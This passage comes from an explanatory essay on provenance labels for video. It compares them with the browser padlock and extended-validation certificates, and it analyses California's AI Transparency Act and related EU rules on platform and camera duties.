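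Most of the experiments recorded people's reactions in one short session. Over months, viewers might learn that a valid label doesn't prove that a caption is accurate, or they might stop noticing the label.

A more useful test would show people genuine signed videos, half with true captions and half with false ones. One group would see no label, a second would see "Captured with a camera", and a third would see the same label with the signing date. If the camera label raised belief in true and false captions equally, it would make viewers more trusting but no better at telling the two apart. The date should help viewers spot old footage passed off as new, but it should not help them spot a fire captioned as a missile strike if the caption gives the right day.

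The feed should also include genuine unsigned videos, such as a bystander's footage of a police beating. AI labels seem to make unlabelled pictures slightly more believable, but camera labels could make unlabelled footage less believable. WITNESS fears this would harm people who can't sign what they film. The experiment could measure the effect by comparing belief in the same unsigned footage with and without camera labels on the surrounding posts.

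## What the browser padlock taught about security icons

Since Netscape in the 1990s, web browsers have used a small padlock to show the result of a cryptographic check. Media labels have not yet been tested on the public for nearly as long. In 2023 Google removed the padlock from the address bar in Chrome, the most popular browser, partly because most people misunderstood it.

### What the padlock proved

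The padlock meant that the browser had loaded the page over HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. A visit to an HTTPS site goes roughly like this:

1. The site's server sends a certificate that links a public key to a domain, such as example.com.
2. The browser checks the certificate's dates and issuer, as a media validator does, and checks that it covers the domain in the address bar.
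3. The browser and the server agree on a secret key for this visit. The server signs a record of the exchange, which proves that it holds the certificate's private key now.
4. They use the secret key to encrypt everything they send each other.

A browser padlock means the connection to the site is encrypted, so someone on the same café network can't read the page or change it on the way. But for most site certificates, the issuer checks only that the applicant controls the domain. A thief who registers the invented domain mybank-login.example can get a genuine certificate for it and copy the bank's login page. The browser would still show a padlock because the connection is encrypted, even though the customer's password goes to the thief.

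### What people took it to mean

In *It builds trust with the customers* (2022), Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark showed a mock web shop to 1,880 Chrome users in the US. At the end, they asked participants what the padlock meant and let them choose several answers. The most popular answer was "The website is secure", at 74%, and 51% thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data. Only 11% chose a secure connection and nothing else, while 59% chose it along with other answers and 30% did not choose it.

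The 11% figure comes from strict marking, because participants were marked wrong if they also ticked "the website is secure", even if they meant it as a loose way of saying the same thing. The 30% who missed the connection altogether are clearer evidence of misunderstanding. Fiona Carroll reports in *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* that only 5% of adults in Britain understood the icon.

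The padlock also made people more likely to say they would continue with their order. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the shop with a padlock, a neutral icon or no icon. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue, compared with 53% with the neutral icon and 50% with no icon.

Participants then saw the panel that opens from the icon, which states that the "connection is secure". Among those who had noticed that the padlock was missing from the bare address bar, the share willing to order rose from 17% to 78%. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues see this as an argument for explaining connection security in the panel, where there is room for words. Some of the rise makes sense, because it is reasonable to want a secure connection before typing in a card number. But participants had learned nothing about whether the shop would send the goods. An accurate sentence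 about the connection seems to have reassured them about the shop as well, so viewers could still misread a precisely worded video label.

### Padlocks on phishing sites

In 2013 only 14% of the million most popular websites supported HTTPS. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of page loads in Chrome that used it rose from about 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. Criminals adopted HTTPS too. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) reports that nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, had a padlock by then, and that the FBI was warning people not to treat the padlock as a reason to trust a site.

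A padlock, like a camera signature, is strong evidence only while few fakes have one. Suppose that early on 14% of honest sites and 1% of phishing sites had a padlock (the phishing figures in this example are invented). A padlock would then multiply the odds that a site was honest by 14. If the shares later rose to 98% and 95%, it would raise those odds by only about 3%. The encryption would work as well as before, but the padlock, which never certified honesty, would have lost nearly all its value as a clue to it.

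A label like "Captured with a camera" could lose its value, as the padlock did, if forgers routinely start filming fake videos off a screen. A signature in the BBC's name should hold its value better because it is harder to get.

In September 2023, Chrome 117 replaced the padlock with a "tune" icon, commonly used for settings. Google's developers wanted an icon that did not suggest trustworthiness and looked easier to click. In the mock-shop survey, 40% of people had clicked the tune icon and 50% the padlock. But in a live trial in Chrome, people with a neutral icon opened the site controls more often. The live trial deserves more weight because survey participants had been told to look for security information. On iPhones, where tapping the padlock did nothing, Google planned to remove it.

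### A second "Stripe, Inc"

Extended validation (EV) certificates were meant to identify the organisation behind a website, whereas an ordinary certificate identifies only the domain. The issuer checked the applicant's legal identity, which took days or weeks and cost more, and most browsers then showed the company's legal name and country beside the web address. Under the industry's guidelines, a main purpose of EV certificates was to tell users who that organisation was, but the certificates did not guarantee that the company was honest or safe to deal with.

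In 2017, to test EV certificates, the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc", the same name as the payments company incorporated in Delaware, and got an EV certificate for it from the issuer Comodo. Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018) quotes his account that it took less than an hour and about $177. This was legal because every US state runs its own company register, as *Final part of phishing with EV* explains, so a name taken in one state may be free in another.

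Apple's Safari browser made the problem worse by showing the company name instead of the web address. In his link blog entry *12th December 2017*, Willison (2017) quotes Carroll's point that an attacker would not even need a convincing domain.

Comodo revoked the certificate in March 2018, according to Sectigo's *On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe*. The security writer Scott Helme objected in *The power to revoke lies with the CA* that the certificate was valid and properly issued. In April, Hardeman (2018) complained on a Mozilla mailing list that another issuer had issued a certificate to the Kentucky company. Ryan Sleevi replied that the certificate fully complied with the EV guidelines.

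Revoking the certificate removed one example of the problem without fixing its cause. Carroll's company existed and was named Stripe, and he controlled the website. The browser displayed the company's name correctly, but a customer of the better-known Stripe would have wrongly concluded that the site belonged to the company they knew.

DigiCert (2018), another issuer, conceded that researchers could legitimately get such certificates. It described a check that flags a new application if another DigiCert account already has an EV certificate for an organisation with the same name. This check would miss a namesake whose certificate came from a competitor. IPTC's rule against duplicate names avoids this gap because it covers a single list.

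A legal name can also make a genuine site look wrong. The personal finance site mint.com had a certificate in the name of its owner, "Intuit Inc.", so a careful customer looking for "Mint" might have thought the real site was fake. Viewers of a signed news video have a similar problem when the label names the editing program instead of the broadcaster.

### What happened when Chrome hid the company name

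Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web’s Identity Crisis*, tested whether the company name affected what people did on real websites. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the name from a random 1% of users of its standard version and kept it for another 1%. Each group included millions of copies of the browser. Users without the name still saw the padlock. These were the results on sites with EV certificates:

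| Behaviour | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to these sites, as a share of all page visits | 6.18% | 6.18% |
| Forms submitted per 100 page visits | 43.45 | 43.49 |
| Downloads started per 100 page visits | 3.77 | 3.44 |
| Saved card details used when Chrome offered them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Security panel opened, as a share of page visits | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. For forms, the experiment was large enough to make an average effect of more than about 0.4 per 100 visits in either direction unlikely. People who saw the name opened the panel about twelve times as often but hardly used its controls more often overall. They may have been curious about the name, or clicked it by accident because it took up a lot of space.

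The researchers also looked at the 20 most visited EV sites. After they corrected for 60 comparisons, one difference remained. Users who weren't shown the name visited one site 14.3 times on average, compared with 18.6 times for users who were. The name may have mattered there, although the researchers did not adjust those figures for how much each person browsed.

Hiding the name simulated a phishing site that looked identical to the real one but lacked its EV certificate. If people had relied on the name, many should have hesitated when it disappeared. The experiment could not detect someone who grew suspicious and typed a false password, and the name might have helped more on a site with an obviously odd address. Still, the experiment gives better evidence than any survey can on whether people notice a missing sign of identity. It suggests that few viewers would notice a missing label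 on a fake BBC clip, even if every genuine clip had one.

Showing people a wrong detail had little more effect than leaving one out. Thompson and colleagues showed 1,242 people in the US and UK a login page for PayPal or HSBC, some with the company's country given as Mexico, Russia or Brazil. The country made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in, and at most 8% of any group mentioned it as strange.

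By then, Safari had stopped showing company names. Later in 2019, Chrome and Firefox moved them from the address bar to the panel.

YouTube could test its camera label the same way, by hiding it from a small random group and seeing whether that group shares or reports the videos differently. In the padlock survey, half the participants clicked the padlock when asked where they would look for more information. In ordinary browsing, people who could see a company name opened the padlock's panel on one in 400 page visits. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about experiments in which researchers point participants to a provenance label.

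### How far the comparison with video holds

The padlock and the provenance label share two weaknesses. Even a valid identity can mislead people who draw the wrong conclusion from a familiar name. People also tend to read an icon as approval, as they did in experiments with media labels. Arizona's Secretary of State invited this second mistake when he compared Content Credentials to a blue checkmark.

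But a browser has more control, because it makes the connection and can refuse to load a page when the check fails. In October 2026 someone told Mozilla, which makes Firefox, that private keys belonging to the certificate issuer eMudhra had been compromised, which could let attackers issue certificates for other people's websites. According to Mozilla's Dennis Jackson, in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, the report arrived at 20:06 UTC and Firefox was blocking the affected certificates by 22:59. Users did not have to update or restart Firefox. Chrome also blocked the same keys without an update or restart, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026).

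Mozilla sends its browsers a central list of blocked certificates, so users don't have to switch on a check. The tools that accepted Horshack's forged Nikon picture relied on users to do that. Makers of media validators could send out a similar list, which is probably the most useful thing they could copy from browsers.

Site owners also have a strong reason to fix a failing certificate, because a warning page drives visitors away. Google plans for Chrome to show a full-page warning from 15 March 2027 for sites whose certificates depend on ECDSA P-256 issuer keys, according to *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). The change is part of a move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Site owners can install new certificates before then, but a broadcaster can't replace the signature in every copy of a video that people have already downloaded, so media validators can't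 stop accepting an old type of key as easily.

Copying also separates a video from the site that identifies its publisher. When someone opens the BBC's website, the browser checks that it has reached the holder of the BBC's domain, but for a copied BBC clip on YouTube, it checks only that it has reached YouTube. The publisher's identity therefore has to be stored in the file, and the platform may remove it. Hardly anyone notices when a platform does this, so it loses few visitors.

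### Marking the normal case or the exception

Thompson and colleagues recommended active warnings about suspicious sites over passive signs of approval. In their slides for the 2019 study, they used the comparison of a car, which has a check-engine light but no light that stays on when the engine is fine. The slides also showed Chrome's plan for encrypted sites. Chrome would first drop the word "Secure" from the address bar, and eventually the padlock too.

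Chrome labelled unencrypted pages "Not Secure" for years, but since October 2026 it has by default asked users for permission before opening an unencrypted connection to a public site. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that people can overlook a passive label and that it appears only after the connection has exposed their data. A label in a video's description also appears late, because most people who open the description will have started watching.

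Warning only about exceptions works if exceptions are rare. When Google tried the new setting on a small share of users, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. One reason is that Chrome doesn't keep warning people about an unencrypted site they visit regularly, but a video feed is nearly all new material. Even if 98% of videos had a valid signature, someone who scrolls past 200 videos a day would see four warnings a day. If only about 0.2% of videos had manifests, the rate IPTC found for images on news sites, nearly every video would carry a warning, and people would soon ignore the warnings.

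An attacker on the network can read or change what a user receives over an unencrypted connection, whoever owns the site. A missing manifest doesn't expose a video's viewer to that kind of danger. The owner of a public website can also end the browser's warnings by getting a free certificate, but a witness can't film an event again with a signing camera.

For now, it makes sense to mark signed videos, as it made sense to mark encrypted sites when they were unusual. The mark should look neutral, like the tune icon, and not like a tick or a shield. Platforms should warn only about definite faults, such as a signature from a revoked certificate, and not about every changed hash.

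If nearly every video were signed, a mark meaning only "signed" would become as uninformative as the padlock. The publisher's name and the signing date would still be worth showing, because they differ from one video to the next. When browsers dropped the padlock, they kept the domain name in the address bar for the same reason.

Displaying a name doesn't make people read it, though. In another survey, Thompson and colleagues showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page whose address belonged to tinyurl.com. They tested seven address bar designs, most of them meant to draw attention to the real domain. When asked to identify the website, 85% said Google, and no design made people significantly less comfortable about logging in.

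Viewers who see a BBC logo in a video may likewise miss another signer's name underneath. The researchers proposed that browsers look for suspicious addresses themselves, for example by warning about a domain that closely resembles a popular one. For the same reason, it would be better for platforms to check a video's logo against its signer than to leave that to viewers.

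## California's law on showing provenance to viewers

Platforms such as YouTube and LinkedIn now decide whether to keep a video's provenance record and how to show it. From 1 January 2027, the California AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to keep the record and show it to viewers. A year later, it will require new cameras and phones to record basic provenance data by default.

The act began in 2024 as a law about AI-generated media. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) added the duties on platforms and camera makers. On 30 September 2026 the governor approved AB 2713, which rewrote the platform duties, and SB 1000, which changed the definitions and took effect immediately.

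California's Legislative Counsel attests in the official PDF of AB 853 that nobody has altered the document since its release. That is probably still true, but AB 2713 has replaced the bill's platform duties, so the unaltered PDF no longer shows current law on them.

### What platforms must do from 2027

The law applies to public-facing social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms, and to stand-alone search engines, if they had more than two million unique monthly users during the past year. A messaging service counts as a mass messaging platform if its users can send something to more than 100 people at once. A broadcaster's own website doesn't seem to fit any of these categories.

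GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the final text, which requires a platform to:

- detect whether content has provenance data;
- show whether that data, or a digital signature, identifies the content as captured by a device, or as generated or substantially altered by AI;
- show clearly and conspicuously whether there is provenance data, whether there is a signature, and the name of any camera or AI system that created or substantially altered the content;
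- let users inspect the "system provenance data", which excludes anything that could reasonably be linked to a particular user;
- avoid knowingly stripping system provenance data or signatures, as far as technically feasible, from content that people upload, view or download.

An early draft of AB 853 would have required platforms to retain any available provenance data, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the weaker final wording, a platform might claim that its software dropped the data without the company's knowledge, though that would be hard to believe after the Washington Post's widely reported test.

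The law requires platforms to act on provenance data only if it follows, or works with, a widely adopted specification from an established standards-setting body. It doesn't name C2PA, but C2PA's standard is the obvious candidate. Apple's Reference Image signature is one company's own system, so platforms could probably ignore it.

SB 1000 sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation (text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026). The attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue to collect it. A single continuing violation would cost a platform about $1.8 million a year, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue. If a court counted each video stripped of its provenance data separately, 1,000 of them would cost $5 million a day.

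### What cameras must record from 2028

AB 853 requires makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders to offer users a hidden record of the maker's name, the device's name and version number, and the date and time. The device must add this record by default. None of these details identifies the person filming.

The duty covers devices that a maker "first produced for sale in the state" on or after 1 January 2028. If that phrase refers to models rather than individual devices, a phone model launched in late 2027 could be sold for years without the feature.

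This part of the law does not mention signatures. Makers must comply only as far as compliance is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted specifications. Many cameras already write their make and model and the time of capture into Exif metadata, an unsigned format that anyone can edit with free software. A maker could therefore argue that a camera complies without signing anything.

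### How the EU's rule differs

Young and colleagues explain that Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. This requirement doesn't certify camera footage, and a video without an AI mark may still be fake. The EU set August 2026 as the start date, and National Law Review reports that California moved its own start date for AI providers to 2 August 2026 to match. When Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026, the EU was still developing a code of practice meant to give providers a way to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher, compared with $5,000 a day in California.

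### One news clip on a covered platform

Suppose that on 5 January 2027 a broadcaster uploads its clip of the flooded street. An editor has trimmed two seconds from the start. The manifest includes the camera's own manifest as an ingredient, a trusted time-stamp, the reporter's name, and an identity assertion that the broadcaster has signed. On a plain reading, the law treats these details as follows:

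| Detail | Must the platform keep it? | Must it be conspicuous to viewers? |
|---|---|---|
| That a record and a signature exist | Yes | Yes |
| The camera's name | Yes | Yes |
| The signing date | Probably | No, but users should be able to inspect it |
| The broadcaster's signature | Yes | Only that there is one |
| The reporter's name | No, because it is personal information | No |

Under YouTube's current rules, this clip would probably not get the "Captured with a camera" label if trimming counts as an edit. The law makes no exception for edited video, so YouTube would still have to tell viewers that the record identifies a camera. A label that viewers find only by opening the description may also not be conspicuous enough to comply.

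The platform will also compress the clip, which changes its hash. The law forbids stripping the manifest but doesn't mention compression. A platform could copy the manifest into the compressed file, where the manifest would fail validation, and argue that it had stripped nothing. It would be more useful for the platform to validate the upload and then sign the compressed version, with the broadcaster's manifest as an ingredient, but the law doesn't require this.

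When a manifest fails validation, C2PA advises hiding it from the public. But California law requires the platform to show whether provenance data is attached, and makes no exception for data that fails validation.

The platform must also let users inspect the record by displaying it, linking to another site that does, or offering a download. AB 853 originally described the download as a copy of the content with its data attached, which a user could have loaded into an independent validator. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of AB 2713, copyright owners privately complained that this would encourage piracy. The legislature changed the download to the data alone, in a format that people can't easily attach to other content.

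Without the video, a user can read the broadcaster's assertions but can't recompute the hash. If the platform does let people download the video, it must not knowingly strip the record from that copy.

### Signer, validity and accuracy

The law doesn't expressly require a platform to check whether a file has changed since it was signed, which is the first of the five questions about a signed video. It doesn't mention trust lists, certificates or revocation. Read literally, it would let a platform display "Digital signature: yes" for a video whose signature fails verification, or whose signer created the signing key that same day.

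A court might reject this reading, because the platform must give users enough information to identify the content's "authenticity, origin, or history of modification", and a broken signature hardly does that. But since the list uses "or", the platform could reply that it met the requirement by giving the origin.

The second and third questions concern the key and its holder. California law defines a digital signature as a method that identifies whoever attests to the signed information, but the prominent display need only show whether a signature exists. Viewers of the flood clip might therefore see the camera's model but not the broadcaster's name. The publisher's name would be much more useful than the camera model for detecting a fake BBC report.

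California's law requires a platform to relay the provenance record's information about a camera or AI system, but the platform doesn't have to investigate whether that information is true. If a Nikon Z6 III had signed a picture it did not take, a platform could still comply by naming that camera.

The law requires nothing that would answer the fifth question, whether the content is accurate. It uses the word "authenticity" without defining it. Even the date need not appear beside the video, although California will require new cameras to record it. A visible date could have shown viewers that the fuel depot clip captioned "Tehran tonight" was old.

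Some descriptions of the law claim more for provenance data than it can show. The committee's analysis of AB 2713 describes California's plan as labelling AI content "fake" and much real content "real", and predicts that users will be able to rely on provenance data to identify trustworthy content. *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, describes provenance data as a signal of "whether content depicts reality". By that description, *Panorama*'s misleading edit of Trump's speech would have counted as real because it consisted of camera footage.

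According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz told MIT Technology Review that he has to keep explaining to lawmakers that the labels are meant to show where something came from, not whether it is true.

### Why require platforms to keep records?

Signing every video gains a broadcaster little if platforms delete the manifests. Despite voluntary commitments, platforms were still doing this when the Post ran its test in late 2025. A legal duty to keep the manifests also means that a platform can no longer use its competitors' inaction as an excuse.

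The duties on platforms and on cameras depend on each other. In the earlier calculation with invented figures, only 0.9% of genuine videos on YouTube had a camera label. If the platform duties raised the share of signed videos that arrive in a qualifying form from 20% to 80%, and platforms labelled all of them, still only 4% of genuine videos would have a label, because so few cameras sign. If the camera duties then raised the share of videos filmed on a signing device from 10% to 80%, and the share of those with signing on from 50% to 90%, about 58% would have a label. A missing label would then raise a viewer's estimate that a video was fake from 50% to about 70%, assuming no fakes have one. But 42% of genuine videos would still be unlabelled, including those from people with older phones, so WITNESS's worry about unsigned evidence would become more pressing.

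### Microsoft's objections

The calculation fails if forgers can easily get the label. Writing before the 2026 amendments, Young and colleagues warned that the law may spread manipulated information because it covers any data in a widely adopted format, including unsigned Exif metadata. A forger could type a camera's name into a fake video's metadata so that the platform displays it. If 50% of fakes and 58% of genuine videos had such a label, it would raise the odds that a video was genuine by only about 15%.

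AB 2713 may have made this worse. Under AB 853, the interface had to disclose data that "reliably indicates" where the content came from, so a platform could have argued that unsigned metadata was not reliable enough. Now the interface must reliably indicate what the data identifies, even if the data itself is poor.

SB 1000 defines provenance data as information about a file's origin "and the history of modifications". Ordinary Exif data contains little history, so platforms might be able to argue that the definition doesn't cover it. It would be simpler for the law to require platforms to distinguish signed from unsigned data, as Young and colleagues recommend.

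Their second objection is to visible marks in AI-generated content. Novices can remove such marks, forgers can add them to genuine media, and viewers who trust them may not check the more secure record. California has largely met this objection, because SB 1000 no longer requires AI providers to offer a visible mark.

In a second analysis, from June 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, who also worried that visible labels imply unlabelled content is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected to the change, arguing that visible marks are the most accessible way for consumers to learn quickly where content came from. Platforms must still show information beside the video. A forger has less control over this information than over a mark in the picture, but can influence it by falsifying the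 metadata.

Young and colleagues also object that the law's requirement for hidden AI marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" is impossible to meet. They cite research in which attackers removed watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to the picture or sound. SB 1000 kept this phrase but limits the duty to what is technically feasible. This protects companies from having to do the impossible, but leaves them and the state to argue about what is feasible. Young and colleagues would prefer lawmakers to raise the requirements gradually as methods become ready for wide use.

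The rules on AI edits could also affect genuine footage. SB 1000 lists changes that AI providers don't have to mark, such as cropping and adjusting brightness, but erasing an object isn't on the list. The AI tool that erased the crisp packet from the picture of soldiers would therefore have to add a disclosure. The platform would then have to decide whether the edit had "substantially altered" the picture, a phrase the law doesn't define.

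Microsoft has a commercial interest in these rules because it sells AI services and owns LinkedIn. The Decoder reports that Microsoft made no binding commitment to follow its own recommendations. The objection about unsigned metadata is still sound, but it supports making the law more precise, not letting platforms keep deleting signed records.

### Possible challenges in court

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged the platform or camera duties in court. The closest case concerns AB 2013, a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, and xAI appealed.

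Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the outcome of a challenge depends largely on which test a court applies. Under the most lenient test, a state can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement reasonably serves a substantial public interest and isn't unduly burdensome. Bernal used a stricter test for commercial speech, under which a court also considers whether the law requires more than necessary. Noncommercial speech usually gets even stronger protection.

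Bernal treated the training-data summaries as commercial partly because they help customers compare AI models. A label under a stranger's video of a protest is less connected to a sale, so a platform could argue that the strictest test applies. The trade group NetChoice is already challenging a separate California law that will require social media platforms to display mental health warnings. According to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*, NetChoice argues that the state can't force services to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government.

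The provenance duties should be easier to defend if the state enforces them as written. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts rather than judgements. A platform can check whether a file contains a signature. If California made platforms call a video "real", it would require a judgement that no signature can support.
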